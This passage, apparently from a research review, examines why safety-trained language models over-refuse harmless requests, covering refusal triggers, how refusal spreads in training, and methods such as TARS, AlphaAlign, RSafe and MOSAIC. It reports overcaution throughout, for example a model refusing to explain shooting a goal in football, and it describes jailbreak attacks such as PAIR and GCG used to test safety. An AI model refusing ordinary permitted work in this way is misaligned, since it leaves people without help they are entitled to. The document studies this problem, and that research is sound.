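xAI's Grok 4.20 did much better. Its refusal rate was 79 percentage points higher for the riskiest targets than for the harmless ones, the largest gap of any model. This doesn't prove harm reasoning, because the riskiest requests name toxins and pathogens, and a model could simply react to the names. A protein that binds to a toxin might also be an antidote, so the danger of the target is an imperfect guide to the danger of the answer.

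The results for Anthropic's models may not reflect the models' judgement at all. Nearly all of their refusals carried the same reason code, which Weidener and colleagues interpret as a sign of filtering by the company's interface.

Developers keep at least part of the training of all these commercial models secret, so we can't tell from the models' scores whether a particular kind of training teaches them to recognise harm or the words and topics that go with it, but controlled training experiments can show this.

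### Which cues set off a refusal

A request might open with "explain the steps" and ask how to force open an office's filing cabinet and steal confidential documents. Only the forced entry and the theft are harmful, but in safety training the office, the cabinet, the documents and the phrase "explain the steps" appear next to a refusal just as often.

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) call these harmless parts of a request refusal triggers. To extract them, the team had GPT-4o list the harmless events in each harmful training request, then rewrite the request with as few changes as possible so that only the harmless content remained. The filing-cabinet request became one about getting documents out of the cabinet "legally and securely". The team then checked whether GPT-4o would answer the new version, and repeated the extraction if it refused.

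They then trained a version of Llama 3 whose earlier safety training had been undone. It refused 3.6% of the triggers before the new training, and all of them after training only on harmful requests paired with refusals. But it also refused 96% of much looser paraphrases, so its behaviour was closer to blanket avoidance.

A second run gave most of the weight to harmless requests with helpful answers, and it is more informative:

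| Test request | Refused |
|---|---|
| Extracted trigger | 71.4% |
| Reworded, with the same people, things and actions | 70.6% |
| One detail may be dropped | 64.3% |
| Any details may be dropped | 45.4% |

Rewording alone made almost no difference, while removing content made a large one. This suggests that the model had attached refusal to the subject of a request more than to its exact phrasing, although the paraphrases often kept key nouns such as "filing cabinet". (Phrasing can matter too, as o3's opposite answers to the two versions of the pyrotechnics question show.)

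Xue and colleagues also examined the activations of a Llama 2 model trained on refusals. They compared its activations on ordinary questions from a chatbot dataset called Koala with its activations on the triggers. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and averaged it over the layers from the fifteenth onward. For each question, they kept the 5 to 20 most similar triggers. The questions the model refused were more similar to their nearest triggers than the questions it answered were to theirs.

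We would expect this correlation if triggers cause over-refusal, but it doesn't show that they do. Two prompts can have similar activations because they share wording, subject or apparent intent, and even a probe trained to detect harm may respond to wording. The refused questions might also have been closer to the original harmful requests.

*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) gives more direct causal evidence. A typical safety response has two parts, a refusal statement ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and a rationale that explains the problem. Kim and Kim trained models on 256 harmful requests whose responses contained only the rationale, then added the refusal statement back to the roughly 51 responses whose requests contained one chosen word. They tested the models on 50 harmless questions containing that word. For "shoot", one such question might be where to shoot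 a good photo.

| Word | Answered, no refusal statements in training | Answered, statement attached to this word | Answered, statement attached to another word |
|---|---|---|---|
| drug | 80% | 70% | 80–86% |
| kill | 82% | 76% | 80–86% |
| money | 60% | 36% | 42% |
| steal | 64% | 52% | 64–70% |
| shoot | 88% | 72% | 88–90% |

In every row, attaching the statement to a word made the model answer fewer harmless questions containing that word. The result for "money" is weaker than it looks, because attaching the statement to any of the other words also cut compliance to 42%. The drop for "kill" is only three questions. But the effects for "shoot" and "steal" are clear and limited to the chosen word, and they came from only about 51 training examples.

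### Why refusal spreads

A model uses the same parameters to respond to every prompt, so a training step on one prompt also changes its responses to others. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly training on one prompt affects the response to another, using a quantity called the empirical neural tangent kernel.

Let $z(x)$ be the scores that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to every possible first word (strictly, token) of its response to prompt $x$. For a second prompt $x'$, the kernel is

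$$K(x',x) = \nabla_\theta z(x')\, \nabla_\theta z(x)^\top$$

Each entry says how much a parameter change that raises one word's score on $x$ would change a word's score on $x'$. After a small training step on $x$ with target response $y$, the log-probabilities of the first word on $x'$ change by approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta\, A(x')\, K(x',x)\, G(x,y)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $G$ is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the scores on $x$, and $A$ converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities. The kernel is the only factor that involves both prompts.

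Suppose a toy model's score for opening with "Sorry" is a sum of weights, one for each feature of the prompt. "How do I kill a person?" has three features: "how do I", "kill" and "person". If training the model to refuse this question raises each of those weights by 0.1, the question's score rises by 0.3. "How do I kill a Python process?" shares two of the three features, so its score rises by 0.2, although nobody trained the model to refuse it. The score for a question about hurricanes that shares none of the features stays the same. The kernel, which here counts shared features, is 2 between the first two questions and 3 between either question and itself.

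In a real model the kernel is a huge matrix. Lu and colleagues estimated part of it, using only the most likely first words and some of the parameters, and summarised its size as a single number. They then divided this number by the same measure for the kernel of $x'$ with itself. In the toy example, this ratio is two thirds. They did this for 25 toxic prompts, 25 prompts that only sound toxic, and 25 ordinary ones.

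The link between toxic and toxic-sounding prompts was strong before safety training and barely changed during it. So the supervised training didn't teach the model to separate the two groups, and refusals learned on one spread to the other. Qwen2.5-1.5B's probability of refusing a question about "terminating" people the user dislikes rose and fell with its probability of refusing one about eliminating jobs at a company.

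The kernel's size shows that training on one prompt greatly changes the model's response to the other, but it doesn't show the direction of the change. The evidence on direction comes from the refusal rates, which rose for both groups during training.

Kim and Kim's main experiment examines what lesson spreads in the way the kernel describes. They trained four base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions plus the 256 harmful requests, changing only the form of the safety responses. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B. OKTest is another set of harmless prompts with alarming words, and MaliciousInstruct contains harmful requests.

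| Safety responses in training | Answered, XSTest (safe) | Answered, OKTest | Complied, MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal statement, then rationale | 39% | 41% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then rationale | 44% | 46% | 4% |
| Refusal statement only | 48% | 44% | 2% |
| One of 15 varied refusals, then rationale | 55% | 55% | 2% |
| Rationale, then refusal statement | 60% | 54% | 4% |
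| Rationale only | 71% | 60% | 6% |
| Rationale that names the requested act | 80% | 72% | 5% |

The second row is the most surprising, because "Thank you for asking!" has nothing to do with refusing, yet opening every safety response with it caused nearly as many false refusals as opening with an apology. The cause seems to be using the same opening for every harmful request. To produce it, a model only has to detect something those requests have in common, such as risky vocabulary. By contrast, an explanation of why counterfeiting money is a crime has to fit the particular request.

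This supports one of the explanations suggested earlier for the Qwen result, that refusals spread easily because they are all alike. Response length doesn't explain the difference, since a one-sentence rationale about as long as the refusal statement still produced far fewer false refusals. The pattern also held for models with up to 72 billion parameters and for safety datasets eight times as large.

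### What the remedies achieved, and what they cost

Xue and colleagues' remedy is to train the model to answer the triggers. They combined supervised training on refusals with either 248 answered requests of this kind or about 22,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset. On the Llama 3 model, refusals on OR-Bench's hard subset fell from 99.9% with Alpaca to 59.2% with the trigger data, and refusals of school mathematics problems fell from 95.8% to 1.0%. Compliance with harmful requests on the SORRY-Bench test also rose, from 1.4% to 8.0%.

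The comparison may make the remedy look more effective than it is, because a model that refuses nearly all school mathematics is an unusually bad baseline. When Lu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 refusals, it refused about 41% of 1,319 OR-Bench prompts, a smaller share than Xue and colleagues' improved model refused on the hard subset. The starting models and training set-ups differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the training recipe matters at least as much as the trigger data.

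Lu and colleagues try to weaken the link between safe and toxic prompts before safety training. They train the model on 250 safe XSTest questions and 500 toxic prompts, with a loss that pushes the two groups' representations apart in a middle layer. In the toy example, this would mean giving the Python question its own version of the "kill" feature. They then apply ordinary supervised safety training. The percentages below compare safety training with and without the extra stage. The "safe responses" figure is averaged over five sets of harmful prompts.

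| Model | OR-Bench prompts answered | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34% → 71% | 95% → 94% |
| Llama-3-8B | 59% → 85% | 93% → 91% |

Simply adding the XSTest questions to the safety training, with helpful answers, worked less well. It raised the OR-Bench figure to 53% on the Qwen model and left it at 59% on the Llama model. The extra stage reduced general ability more than safety. On Llama-3-8B, accuracy on OpenBookQA, a science quiz, fell from 45% to 39%, and a judge model rated its answers better than the baseline's only 46% of the time.

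Kim and Kim's remedy, leaving out the refusal statement, is the easiest to apply because it only requires editing the training data. Compliance with harmful requests in MaliciousInstruct rose from 2% to 6% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 0% to 6% on Mistral-7B. When the rationales named the requested act, Mistral's compliance reached 8%. On four harder safety benchmarks, including jailbreak attempts, models trained only on rationales did about as well on average as those trained on full refusals. The increase in compliance with direct harmful requests is small compared with the gain on harmless ones.

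### From copied refusals to rewarded answers

Most of these results come from supervised training. Under an outcome-only safety reward, the model has no example refusals to copy and can find other kinds of safe answers.

The argument about the kernel largely carries over. Supervised training follows the gradient of $\log \pi(y \mid x)$ for a supplied response $y$. Reinforcement learning of the GRPO kind samples $n$ responses and, leaving aside clipping and the penalty for drifting from the starting model, follows

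$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} A_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_i \mid x)$$

where $A_i$ is the advantage of response $y_i$. The gradients are of the same kind, so a step on a toxic prompt affects a toxic-sounding one through the same kernel. What spreads is whatever the reward reinforced. If most of the safe responses are refusals, as in the Qwen team's guard-only runs, refusal should spread. If most of them are careful partial answers, then careful partial answers should.

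The finding about refusal statements is harder to apply to a safety-only reward, which neither requires nor discourages identical openings. Reinforcement learning might still lead a model to open its refusals with a single phrase, but Kim and Kim's experiment can't show whether it does.

Supervised training shows the model good answers to harmless prompts but never marks a refusal as wrong. In reinforcement learning, a reward that includes helpfulness penalises the model for refusing a harmless prompt whenever another sampled response does better. This might make topic heuristics easier to remove with reinforcement learning, though a safety-only reward wouldn't correct these refusals.

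Xue and colleagues came closest to a direct test when they used reinforcement learning to train the same Llama 3 model with a rule-based reward that checks whether a response is harmful. They again combined harmful requests with either Alpaca or the trigger data. The first five rows show refusals of harmless prompts, and the last two show compliance with harmful ones.

| Test | Before training | Supervised, Alpaca | RL, Alpaca | RL, trigger data |
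|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions (Koala) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 6.7% | 4.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0% | 95.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Database queries (SQL-1K) | 0.8% | 99.1% | 2.1% | 1.3% |
| Harmless half of JailbreakBench | 10% | 96% | 67% | 18% |
| OR-Bench, hard subset | 16.8% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 57.1% |
| Harmful: SORRY-Bench | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.2% | 25.3% |
| Harmful: HEx-PHI | 84.6% | 0% | 0.3% | 9.7% |

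With Alpaca, supervised training spread refusal to almost every kind of prompt. Reinforcement learning caused few refusals of ordinary questions, mathematics and database queries, but the model still refused almost every prompt in OR-Bench's hard subset. A topic heuristic would produce this pattern, which resembles the behaviour of the Qwen team's guard-only model. The trigger data greatly reduced these refusals, but it weakened safety more than it did under supervised training, with compliance on SORRY-Bench tripling to 25.3%.

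This result comes from one model. Its training included harmless instructions, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of a safety-only reward. The refusal counts also rely on keywords such as "sorry", which can misclassify replies. In the XSTest study, the same method counted GPT-4's reply about disposing of a dead hamster as a refusal because it began by offering condolences. But such errors are unlikely to explain a rise from 17% to 98%.

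Xue and colleagues ran the paraphrase test and the comparison of activations only on supervised models, and the other two studies trained their models without reinforcement learning. The results therefore don't show whether a rewarded model reacts to words or to subjects, or whether its kernel stays as stable as in supervised training. Researchers could test this by training a model on harmful prompts with an outcome-only safety reward, then giving it the reworded triggers and the harmless "shoot" questions.

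## Does training on harmless and borderline prompts produce better judgement?

When Xue and colleagues used harmless training requests that closely resembled the harmful ones, the model they trained with rewards refused far fewer harmless prompts, but its compliance with harmful ones on SORRY-Bench tripled. Better judgement would have reduced refusals without making the model less safe, so this model may simply have become more willing to answer anything.

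Kim and colleagues tried to achieve both with TARS (Training Adaptive Reasoners for Safety), which uses reinforcement learning on a mix of harmful, harmless and borderline prompts. They also tested most of its components separately.

### The TARS recipe

TARS starts from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model with 1.5 billion parameters that was not trained to reason before answering. It then trains the model in three stages.

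The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, which gives the model a habit of reasoning. The team collected four responses from DeepSeek-R1 to each of 1,000 harmful prompts, removed those with empty reasoning, and trained on the remaining 3,600 or so. These responses didn't have to be perfectly safe. The team used a low learning rate and only three passes through the data so that the model would still produce varied answers for reinforcement learning to select from. Training with six passes and a learning rate about three times as high gave a narrower and worse range of trade-offs between safety and refusal.

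In the second stage, the team chose 2,000 prompts. The harmful ones come from two public datasets and from attacks the team generated against its own model. Half of the rest are ordinary instructions, such as a question about souvenirs from local markets. The other half are borderline prompts from the easier part of OR-Bench, such as a request for a tutorial on running a clearly fictional parody account of a public figure. The team trained separate models with harmful prompts making up 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the total.

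The third stage is GRPO with eight answers per prompt. For harmful prompts, a moderation classifier gives the answer a score $s_i$ between 0 and 1 in each of several categories, such as hate and violence. For harmless and borderline prompts, a general preference model called GRM scores how well the answer $y$ responds to the prompt $x$, and a sigmoid function $\sigma$ squeezes that score into the range from 0 to 1:

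$$r_s = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \max_i s_i < 0.1 \\ 1 - \max_i s_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad r_n = \sigma(\text{GRM}(x,y))$$

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_f \cdot \begin{cases} r_s & \text{for harmful prompts} \\ r_n & \text{for harmless and borderline prompts} \end{cases}$$

The format reward $r_f$ is 1 if the response has its reasoning markers in the right order and 0 otherwise. An answer whose worst category score is 0.05 earns the full safety reward, and one whose worst score is 0.4 earns 0.6.

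Both scores depend only on the final answer, so this is an answer-level reward. Apart from the format check, the reward on the harmful prompts is an outcome-only safety reward, so all the pressure against refusing comes from the other prompts.

This design requires someone to label every prompt as harmful or harmless in advance, which is difficult for dual-use requests. The safety score is also only a rough guide to what an answer would enable, because it measures qualities such as how hateful or violent the answer is. A calm explanation of how to commit fraud could therefore score well.

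### What happened without harmless prompts

In early runs, the team trained on harmful prompts alone with the safety reward. The reward soon levelled off and the responses became much shorter. When asked "How do I shoot a goal in football?", the resulting model declined to explain. Its reasoning included the possibilities that the user wanted to improve at the sport or meant a video game, and ended with the conclusion that "it's better to err on the side of caution".

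The model's reasoning included the harmless interpretation, but it refused anyway. A reward that never penalises refusals gives a model no incentive to answer, even when it has identified a question as probably innocent.

The team found that the responses were shorter because the model had settled on the shortest kind of reasoning it had seen in the first stage. When the first-stage data included some empty reasoning, the model learned to skip reasoning altogether and answered the football question with a one-line apology. The evidence is a training curve and some sample answers rather than a refusal rate, so it doesn't show how far refusal spread.

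The TARS model trained on an equal mix of harmful and other prompts answered the football question at length, but the answer isn't very good. It advises against aiming for the back of the net, wrongly claiming that referees penalise this. Training on the mix led the model to answer, but a model of this size may not have much judgement for training to bring out.

The team also scored the harmful prompts with the preference model, without adding harmless prompts, and got a similar trade-off between safety and refusal. The collapse therefore seems to come more from a reward that doesn't measure helpfulness than from training only on harmful prompts. The Qwen team's hybrid reward, which also worked without harmless prompts, suggests the same. Kim and colleagues chose the mixture because varying it gave a wider range of models, including safer ones.

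### A different threshold or better judgement?

The team measured safety by attacking each model with harmful requests from the HarmBench test, using four jailbreaking methods, and counting how often the model resisted. It measured over-refusal with the safe questions from XSTest.

Models trained with a larger share of harmful prompts were safer, but they also refused more and reasoned more briefly. This is what we'd expect if the mix of prompts only sets how suspicious a prompt must look before the model refuses it. Raising the share of harmful prompts from 10% to 90% cuts the number of borderline prompts from 900 to 100, so training gives the model less incentive to answer prompts that look suspicious.

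Models trained with borderline prompts refused less than models whose harmless prompts were all ordinary instructions, and were about as safe. This is the paper's best evidence that training prompts can improve a model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and not just its willingness to answer.

Lu and colleagues found a strong link between toxic and toxic-sounding prompts, which suggests why borderline prompts matter. Rewarding a model for answering a toxic-sounding prompt counteracts refusal where it spreads most easily, while rewarding it for answering a question about souvenirs mostly affects how it responds to other kinds of prompts.

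The reward and the reasoning both seem to contribute. Kim and colleagues trained comparison models on the same prompts with supervised fine-tuning and with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Changing the share of harmful prompts had little effect on the safety of either. Reinforcement learning without reasoning did better than supervised training with reasoning, and TARS did better than both. One of the attacks, PAIR, uses another language model to keep rewriting a request until it gets through. When their reasoning was properly formatted, TARS resisted 94% of these attacks and the supervised model resisted 73%.

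It is unclear how much judgement the mixture taught. The first stage of training, which used only harmful prompts and no reward, had already made the model refuse much less than the original Qwen model. Reinforcement learning then made it safer but somewhat less helpful. The harmless and borderline prompts may therefore have preserved a willingness to answer that the model had picked up from DeepSeek-R1.

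The tests are also easier than they look. The safe prompts are short, plain questions, while the harmful ones are jailbreak attempts, often with elaborate framing or a string of odd characters at the end. A model that had only learned to spot jailbreaks could do well on both. XSTest's closely matched unsafe questions would have been a better test, but the evaluation used only the safe half. (TARS also leaves room for improvement: Kim and Kumar later found that it over-refused more than their own method.)

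Newer methods keep the mixture but try to stop one part of it from undoing another. *SAVeR²* trains on safety prompts, benign prompts and reasoning problems together, each with its own reward. Let $g_s$ be the gradient for safety and $g_r$ the gradient for reasoning. If their inner product is negative, a small step that improves safety makes reasoning worse. The method then removes the conflicting part of the safety gradient:

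$$\tilde{g}_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0, \langle g_s, g_r \rangle)}{\lVert g_r \rVert^2}\, g_r$$

For example, if $g_s = (1, -1)$ and $g_r = (0, 1)$, the corrected gradient is $(1, 0)$, which leaves reasoning unchanged to a first approximation. This protects skills such as mathematics and coding, but it doesn't directly protect the model's willingness to answer borderline questions, because a model can start refusing those without getting worse at mathematics.

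### Is longer reasoning a sign of judgement?

Kim and colleagues call TARS adaptive because how much it reasons depends on the prompt. They measured this on SORRY-Bench with the model trained on 50% harmful prompts. The ratio in the last column is calculated from their averages.

| Topic | Reasoning (tokens) | Answer (tokens) | Reasoning ÷ answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 290 | 165 | 1.8 |
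| Help with crimes or torts | 306 | 249 | 1.2 |
| Potentially inappropriate topics | 372 | 316 | 1.2 |
| Potentially unqualified advice | 457 | 609 | 0.8 |

The model reasoned least about hate speech, where the right response is usually obvious, and most about unqualified advice, where it often isn't. When a user asked for advice about removing a car's driver-assistance system, the model considered the legal implications, the need for a professional and the user's possible reasons.

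This pattern is consistent with harm reasoning, but it also has simpler explanations. From the top of the table to the bottom, reasoning gets about 1.6 times as long while answers get 3.7 times as long. A model that plans its answers will reason for longer when it has more to say, and a refusal takes little planning. The figures are also averages by topic, so a model that quickly refused whenever it recognised hate speech as the topic would produce the same pattern. A better test would compare harmful and harmless requests on the same topic.

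Long reasoning can also end in bad judgement. After the first stage of training, before any reinforcement learning, the team asked the model what interest rate to charge on payday loans to maximise profit "without breaking the law". It reasoned for more than a page, concluded the legal maximum was 36%, and then suggested charging 38% or 39%.

### What the separation margins measure

The team also compared how each model internally represents two sets of prompts: the safe XSTest questions and harmful requests modified by GCG, an attack that adds a string of characters optimised to make the model comply. It took each prompt's representation from the last layer, before the model had written any reasoning, and reduced these representations to two dimensions with UMAP. It then fitted a support vector machine, which looks for the straight line that divides two groups of points with the widest gap.

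The method's project page, Carnegie Mellon University's *TARS*, gives the width of the gap for each kind of training:

| Training | Margin |
|---|---|
| TARS | 2.21 |
| DPO | 1.45 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.03 |
| Reinforcement learning without reasoning | 0.88 |

The TARS paper suggests that learning to reason helpfully also improves how the model represents a prompt, because training updates all of its parameters. This is possible, but the margins are weak evidence that TARS learned to recognise harm.

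The biggest problem is that the two sets of prompts differ in form as well as in harm. One contains ordinary questions, and the other contains harmful requests with strange strings of text added. A model could separate the sets perfectly by detecting the strings. The experiment has no harmless requests with strings and no harmful ones without, so we can't tell whether a model is responding to the harm or to the strings. The team also optimised its GCG attacks separately against each model, so the four models may not have received the same attack prompts.

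The projection causes another problem. UMAP tries to keep neighbouring points together, but it doesn't preserve distances, so widths measured on separate maps needn't be comparable. The width also depends on a setting of the support vector machine, which minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 + C \sum_i \xi_i$$

where $w$ sets the direction of the line and the width of the gap (which is $2/\lVert w \rVert$), and each $\xi_i$ measures how far a point strays into the gap or across the line. A smaller $C$ tolerates more straying and so generally allows a wider gap. The paper gives $C$ as 1.0 and the project page gives it as 0.1.

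Finally, methods with larger margins didn't always behave better. Reinforcement learning without reasoning had the smallest margin of the four, but a better trade-off between safety and refusal than supervised training with reasoning.

### Rewarding the right decision

*AlphaAlign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that language models already know a lot about harm from pretraining, and that a reward on the final answer is enough to make them use it. The method needs no examples of safety reasoning. The model gets an instruction to assess the question's safety, then either answer or give a set refusal such as "Sorry, I can't comply".

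The safety reward checks whether the model refused when it should have. Let $V_f$ be 1 if the response has the right format and $V_r$ be 1 if the answer contains a refusal phrase, with both 0 otherwise. For weights $r_f$ and $r_a$, the reward is

$$R_s = \begin{cases} r_f V_f + r_a V_r & \text{for harmful prompts} \\ r_f V_f - r_a V_r & \text{for harmless prompts} \end{cases}$$

On harmless prompts, answers that don't refuse can also earn a helpfulness reward. A reward model scores the group of answers, and those above the group's average get a bonus that grows with their margin above it. The rest get neither a bonus nor a penalty, so that a mediocre answer never receives a lower reward than a refusal. The reward does not depend on what the safety reasoning contains.

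We can apply the refusal part of this reward to the invented set of 150 prompts, with $r_a = 1$. On the 60 harmful prompts, blanket avoidance, the topic heuristic and harm reasoning all score 60. Adding the 60 harmless prompts on other topics cuts blanket avoidance to 0 but leaves the other two at 60. Adding the 30 harmless prompts on risky topics lowers blanket avoidance to −30 and the topic heuristic to 30, while harm reasoning stays at 60. The reward therefore strongly discourages blanket avoidance, but it discourages the topic heuristic only if the training set includes borderline prompts. AlphaAlign's had few. It combined 3,000 harmful prompts, 3,000 ordinary ones and all of XSTest, whose 250 safe questions made up about 4% of the total.

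In one experiment, AlphaAlign trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with the safety reward alone, without the helpfulness bonus. The model began to recognise harmful requests early in training, and its over-refusal rate kept falling. The Qwen team's guard-only reward, also called a safety reward, increased refusals. The difference is that AlphaAlign's reward penalises refusing a harmless prompt.

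The full method also worked well on three chat models. XSTest was in the training data, so Zhang and colleagues measured over-refusal on harmless questions from a different test, CoCoNot. The last two columns give results for two other methods, SCoT and Circuit Breaker. SCoT uses supervised training to teach a model to reason about safety. Circuit Breaker alters the model's activations to interrupt harmful output, without written reasoning.

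| Model | PAIR attacks that succeeded | Harmless questions answered | Answered with SCoT | Answered with Circuit Breaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 67.7% → 4.6% | 88.9% → 91.3% | 74.9% | 87.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.8% → 0.6% | 88.9% → 91.3% | 76.8% | 93.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.4% → 0.2% | 96.3% → 93.1% | 89.4% | 98.9% |

AlphaAlign made all three models much more resistant to attacks. Two of them also answered slightly more harmless questions, while the largest answered slightly fewer. All three over-refused less with AlphaAlign than with SCoT, which suggests that rewarding decisions works better than having a model imitate safety reasoning. But two of the models answered more harmless questions with Circuit Breaker than with AlphaAlign, so written reasoning isn't necessary to keep over-refusal low. AlphaAlign also lowered Llama's score on school mathematics problems by 8.3 points.

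The refusal check is a crude search for phrases such as "I cannot" anywhere in the answer, so in training it would penalise a helpful reply containing "I cannot recommend mixing these products". The evaluation of attacks begins with the same check, which may favour a model trained to produce those phrases.

Zhang and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the resulting reasoning is more than a habit of refusing. The first is a score for how readily a model uses certain words early in its response. For a keyword $w$ of $m$ tokens, a prompt $x$ and a window of $N$ tokens, it adds up the probability that the word comes next at each position:

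$$\text{CKAS}(w, x, N) = \sum_{k=0}^{N-m} P\big(w \mid x, G^{(k)}\big)$$

Here $G^{(k)}$ is the first $k$ tokens of the model's most likely response. On 100 harmful requests disguised by PAIR, training raised the score for words such as "illegal" and lowered it for words that begin a compliant answer, such as "here". This shows that the model now discusses safety first, as instructed, but not that the discussion affects its decision.

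The second is a set of example responses. In one, the user describes a humorous fictional contest at a high school and asks for outrageous exam tactics, in an answer that opens like a guide to cheating. The SCoT model found no violation of its listed policies and suggested, among other things, sending answers by paper plane. The AlphaAlign model reasoned that cheating is unethical and refused. Zhang and colleagues count this as a success because the prompt is labeled "unsafe". But the refusal doesn't address how much a paper plane would help anyone cheat, and a simple rule of refusing requests about cheating would have given the same result.

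### Rewarding a correct label

A chat model has to decide whether a request is harmful and also write a suitable reply. Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RSafe*, trained a model to do only the first part. RSafe is a guard model, which checks the prompts and responses of another model. It receives a list of safety policies, reasons about whether a text violates them, and labels it safe or unsafe. The reward is

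$$\rho = \alpha \cdot \text{fmt} + (1-\alpha) \cdot \text{acc}$$

where fmt is 1 if the output has the required format, and acc is 1 if the format is right and the label is correct.

Training a model to label texts as safe or unsafe makes safety much more like mathematics, because each text has one correct label. A model that calls everything unsafe loses the accuracy reward on every safe text. The reward still doesn't depend on the reasoning, but the model can no longer earn it easily without telling safe texts from unsafe ones.

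Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 10,000 public examples and tested versions without either the reinforcement learning or the reasoning. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of unsafe texts that the model flags with the share of flagged texts that are unsafe.

| Test | No reinforcement learning | No reasoning | Full RSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses: XSTest | 0.374 | 0.474 | 0.816 |
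| Responses: BeaverTails | 0.717 | 0.720 | 0.832 |
| Responses: SafeRLHF | 0.840 | 0.846 | 0.921 |
| Prompts: ToxicChat | 0.668 | 0.652 | 0.728 |
| Prompts: Aegis | 0.819 | 0.815 | 0.849 |
| Prompts: OpenAI Moderation | 0.758 | 0.780 | 0.764 |

The combination helped most on answers to XSTest questions, where alarming words are a poor guide to harm. We can work out what kind of mistake it fixed. If $e$ is the share of texts that a model labels wrongly and $t$ is the share that it correctly flags as unsafe, then

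$$F_1 = \frac{2t}{2t + e} \quad\text{and so}\quad t = \frac{F_1\, e}{2(1-F_1)}$$

The three versions mislabelled 23.1%, 15.1% and 3.0% of the XSTest answers. The formula gives $t$ as 6.9%, 6.8% and 6.7%, so all three caught almost the same number of unsafe answers. Nearly all the improvement must have come from fewer false alarms, the guard model's equivalent of over-refusal.

This result is encouraging, although the training examples came from the same six datasets as the tests. Two guard models that don't write out their reasoning, LlamaGuard3 and WildGuard, scored higher on XSTest, at about 0.93. So reasoning helped this model, but models trained in other ways can do as well without it.

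RSafe also did fairly well on WildGuardTest, a dataset it had not trained on. Its overall F1 score of 0.772 matched LlamaGuard's, and it did better on prompts disguised as jailbreaks (0.668 against 0.609). Its overall score rose to 0.823, with no further training, when it was given the dataset's own list of safety categories. The model must be making some use of the policy's content, because a fixed topic heuristic wouldn't improve when the policy changes.

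A model can label a prompt correctly without answering it well, though. Someone who asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix needs to know which ones to keep apart, and RSafe's reward gives no credit for telling them.

### When the grader is too cautious

All these rewards depend on the grader. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually clear example of what happens when a grader prefers caution. Its method, MOSAIC, trains models that use tools such as file readers and can call a special tool to refuse a task. The model attempts each task four times, and GPT-4o compares every pair of attempts. An attempt earns 1 point for each win and half a point for each tie. GPT-4o sees the reasoning and tool calls as well as the final answer, so the reward isn't based on the answer alone.

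Under the judge's instructions, the model should not refuse benign tasks, and the judge should prefer a helpful response in borderline cases. In one training example, a user asks for a summary of recent research on the sound frequencies used in therapy. The advantages below are calculated from the judge's points, without MOSAIC's smaller rewards for format and length.

| Attempt | Points from the judge | Advantage |
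|---|---|---|
| Finds a research file and summarises it | 2.5 | +1.26 |
| Refuses, citing medical risk | 2.0 | +0.63 |
| Gives general information and suggests seeing a professional | 1.0 | −0.63 |
| Lists common frequency ranges | 0.5 | −1.26 |

The refusal ranked second of four, behind the answer that used the file and ahead of the two that answered without it. Training on this group would make the model more likely to refuse a harmless question and less likely to give a general answer with a sensible warning. The judge may have ranked the two general answers lower because they made health claims without checking any source, but its instructions were not to reward refusals of this kind. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking is more conservative than the instructions, and that a trained model inherits its judge's preferences.

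The effect on the finished models varied. The team tested them on AgentHarm, which pairs each harmful task with a benign one of similar complexity. For instance, one harmful task is to post a fake video of two politicians as if it were real, and its benign counterpart is to generate a nature video and post it online. The gap between the refusal rates on harmful and benign tasks is a rough measure of how well a model tells them apart.

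| Model | Refused, harmful tasks | Refused, benign tasks | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% → 87% | 13% → 15% | 61 → 72 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 86% → 89% | 13% → 23% | 73 → 66 |
| Phi-4 | 94% → 88% | 43% → 19% | 51 → 69 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 98% → 98% | 34% → 39% | 64 → 59 |

The training set included harmful tasks, benign tasks, and tasks that a model could carry out either safely or unsafely. Even so, the gap widened for only two of the four models. Three of the models refused more benign tasks after training. Phi-4 had refused 43% of benign tasks before training, so even a somewhat cautious judge could make it less cautious.

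Most of these changes are small compared with the variation between training runs. Across six more training runs of Qwen2.5-7B with identical settings, the refusal rate on benign tasks ranged from 8% to 31%. This variation also makes it hard to compare judges. When an open model, Kimi-K2, replaced GPT-4o as the judge, the trained model refused 24% of benign tasks. That is more than the 11% in the GPT-4o run the paper compares it with, but well within the range across GPT-4o runs.

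## What changes when partial, safe answers are rewarded?

TARS and AlphaAlign both rely on prompts sorted in advance into harmful and harmless, but gray-area requests are hard to sort this way. A question about how car thieves work might come from a worried owner, a novelist or a thief, and much of a good answer would be the same for all of them. OpenAI's safe-completion training, introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, scores how safe and how useful the answer is, so a model can earn a reward for helping with part of a request.

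In OpenAI's tests, rewarding partial, safe answers made models more helpful and about as safe or safer. It is less clear whether the models learned to work out what an answer would enable someone to do. A 2026 benchmark suggests that models still handle ambiguous requests inconsistently.

### One request in two phrasings

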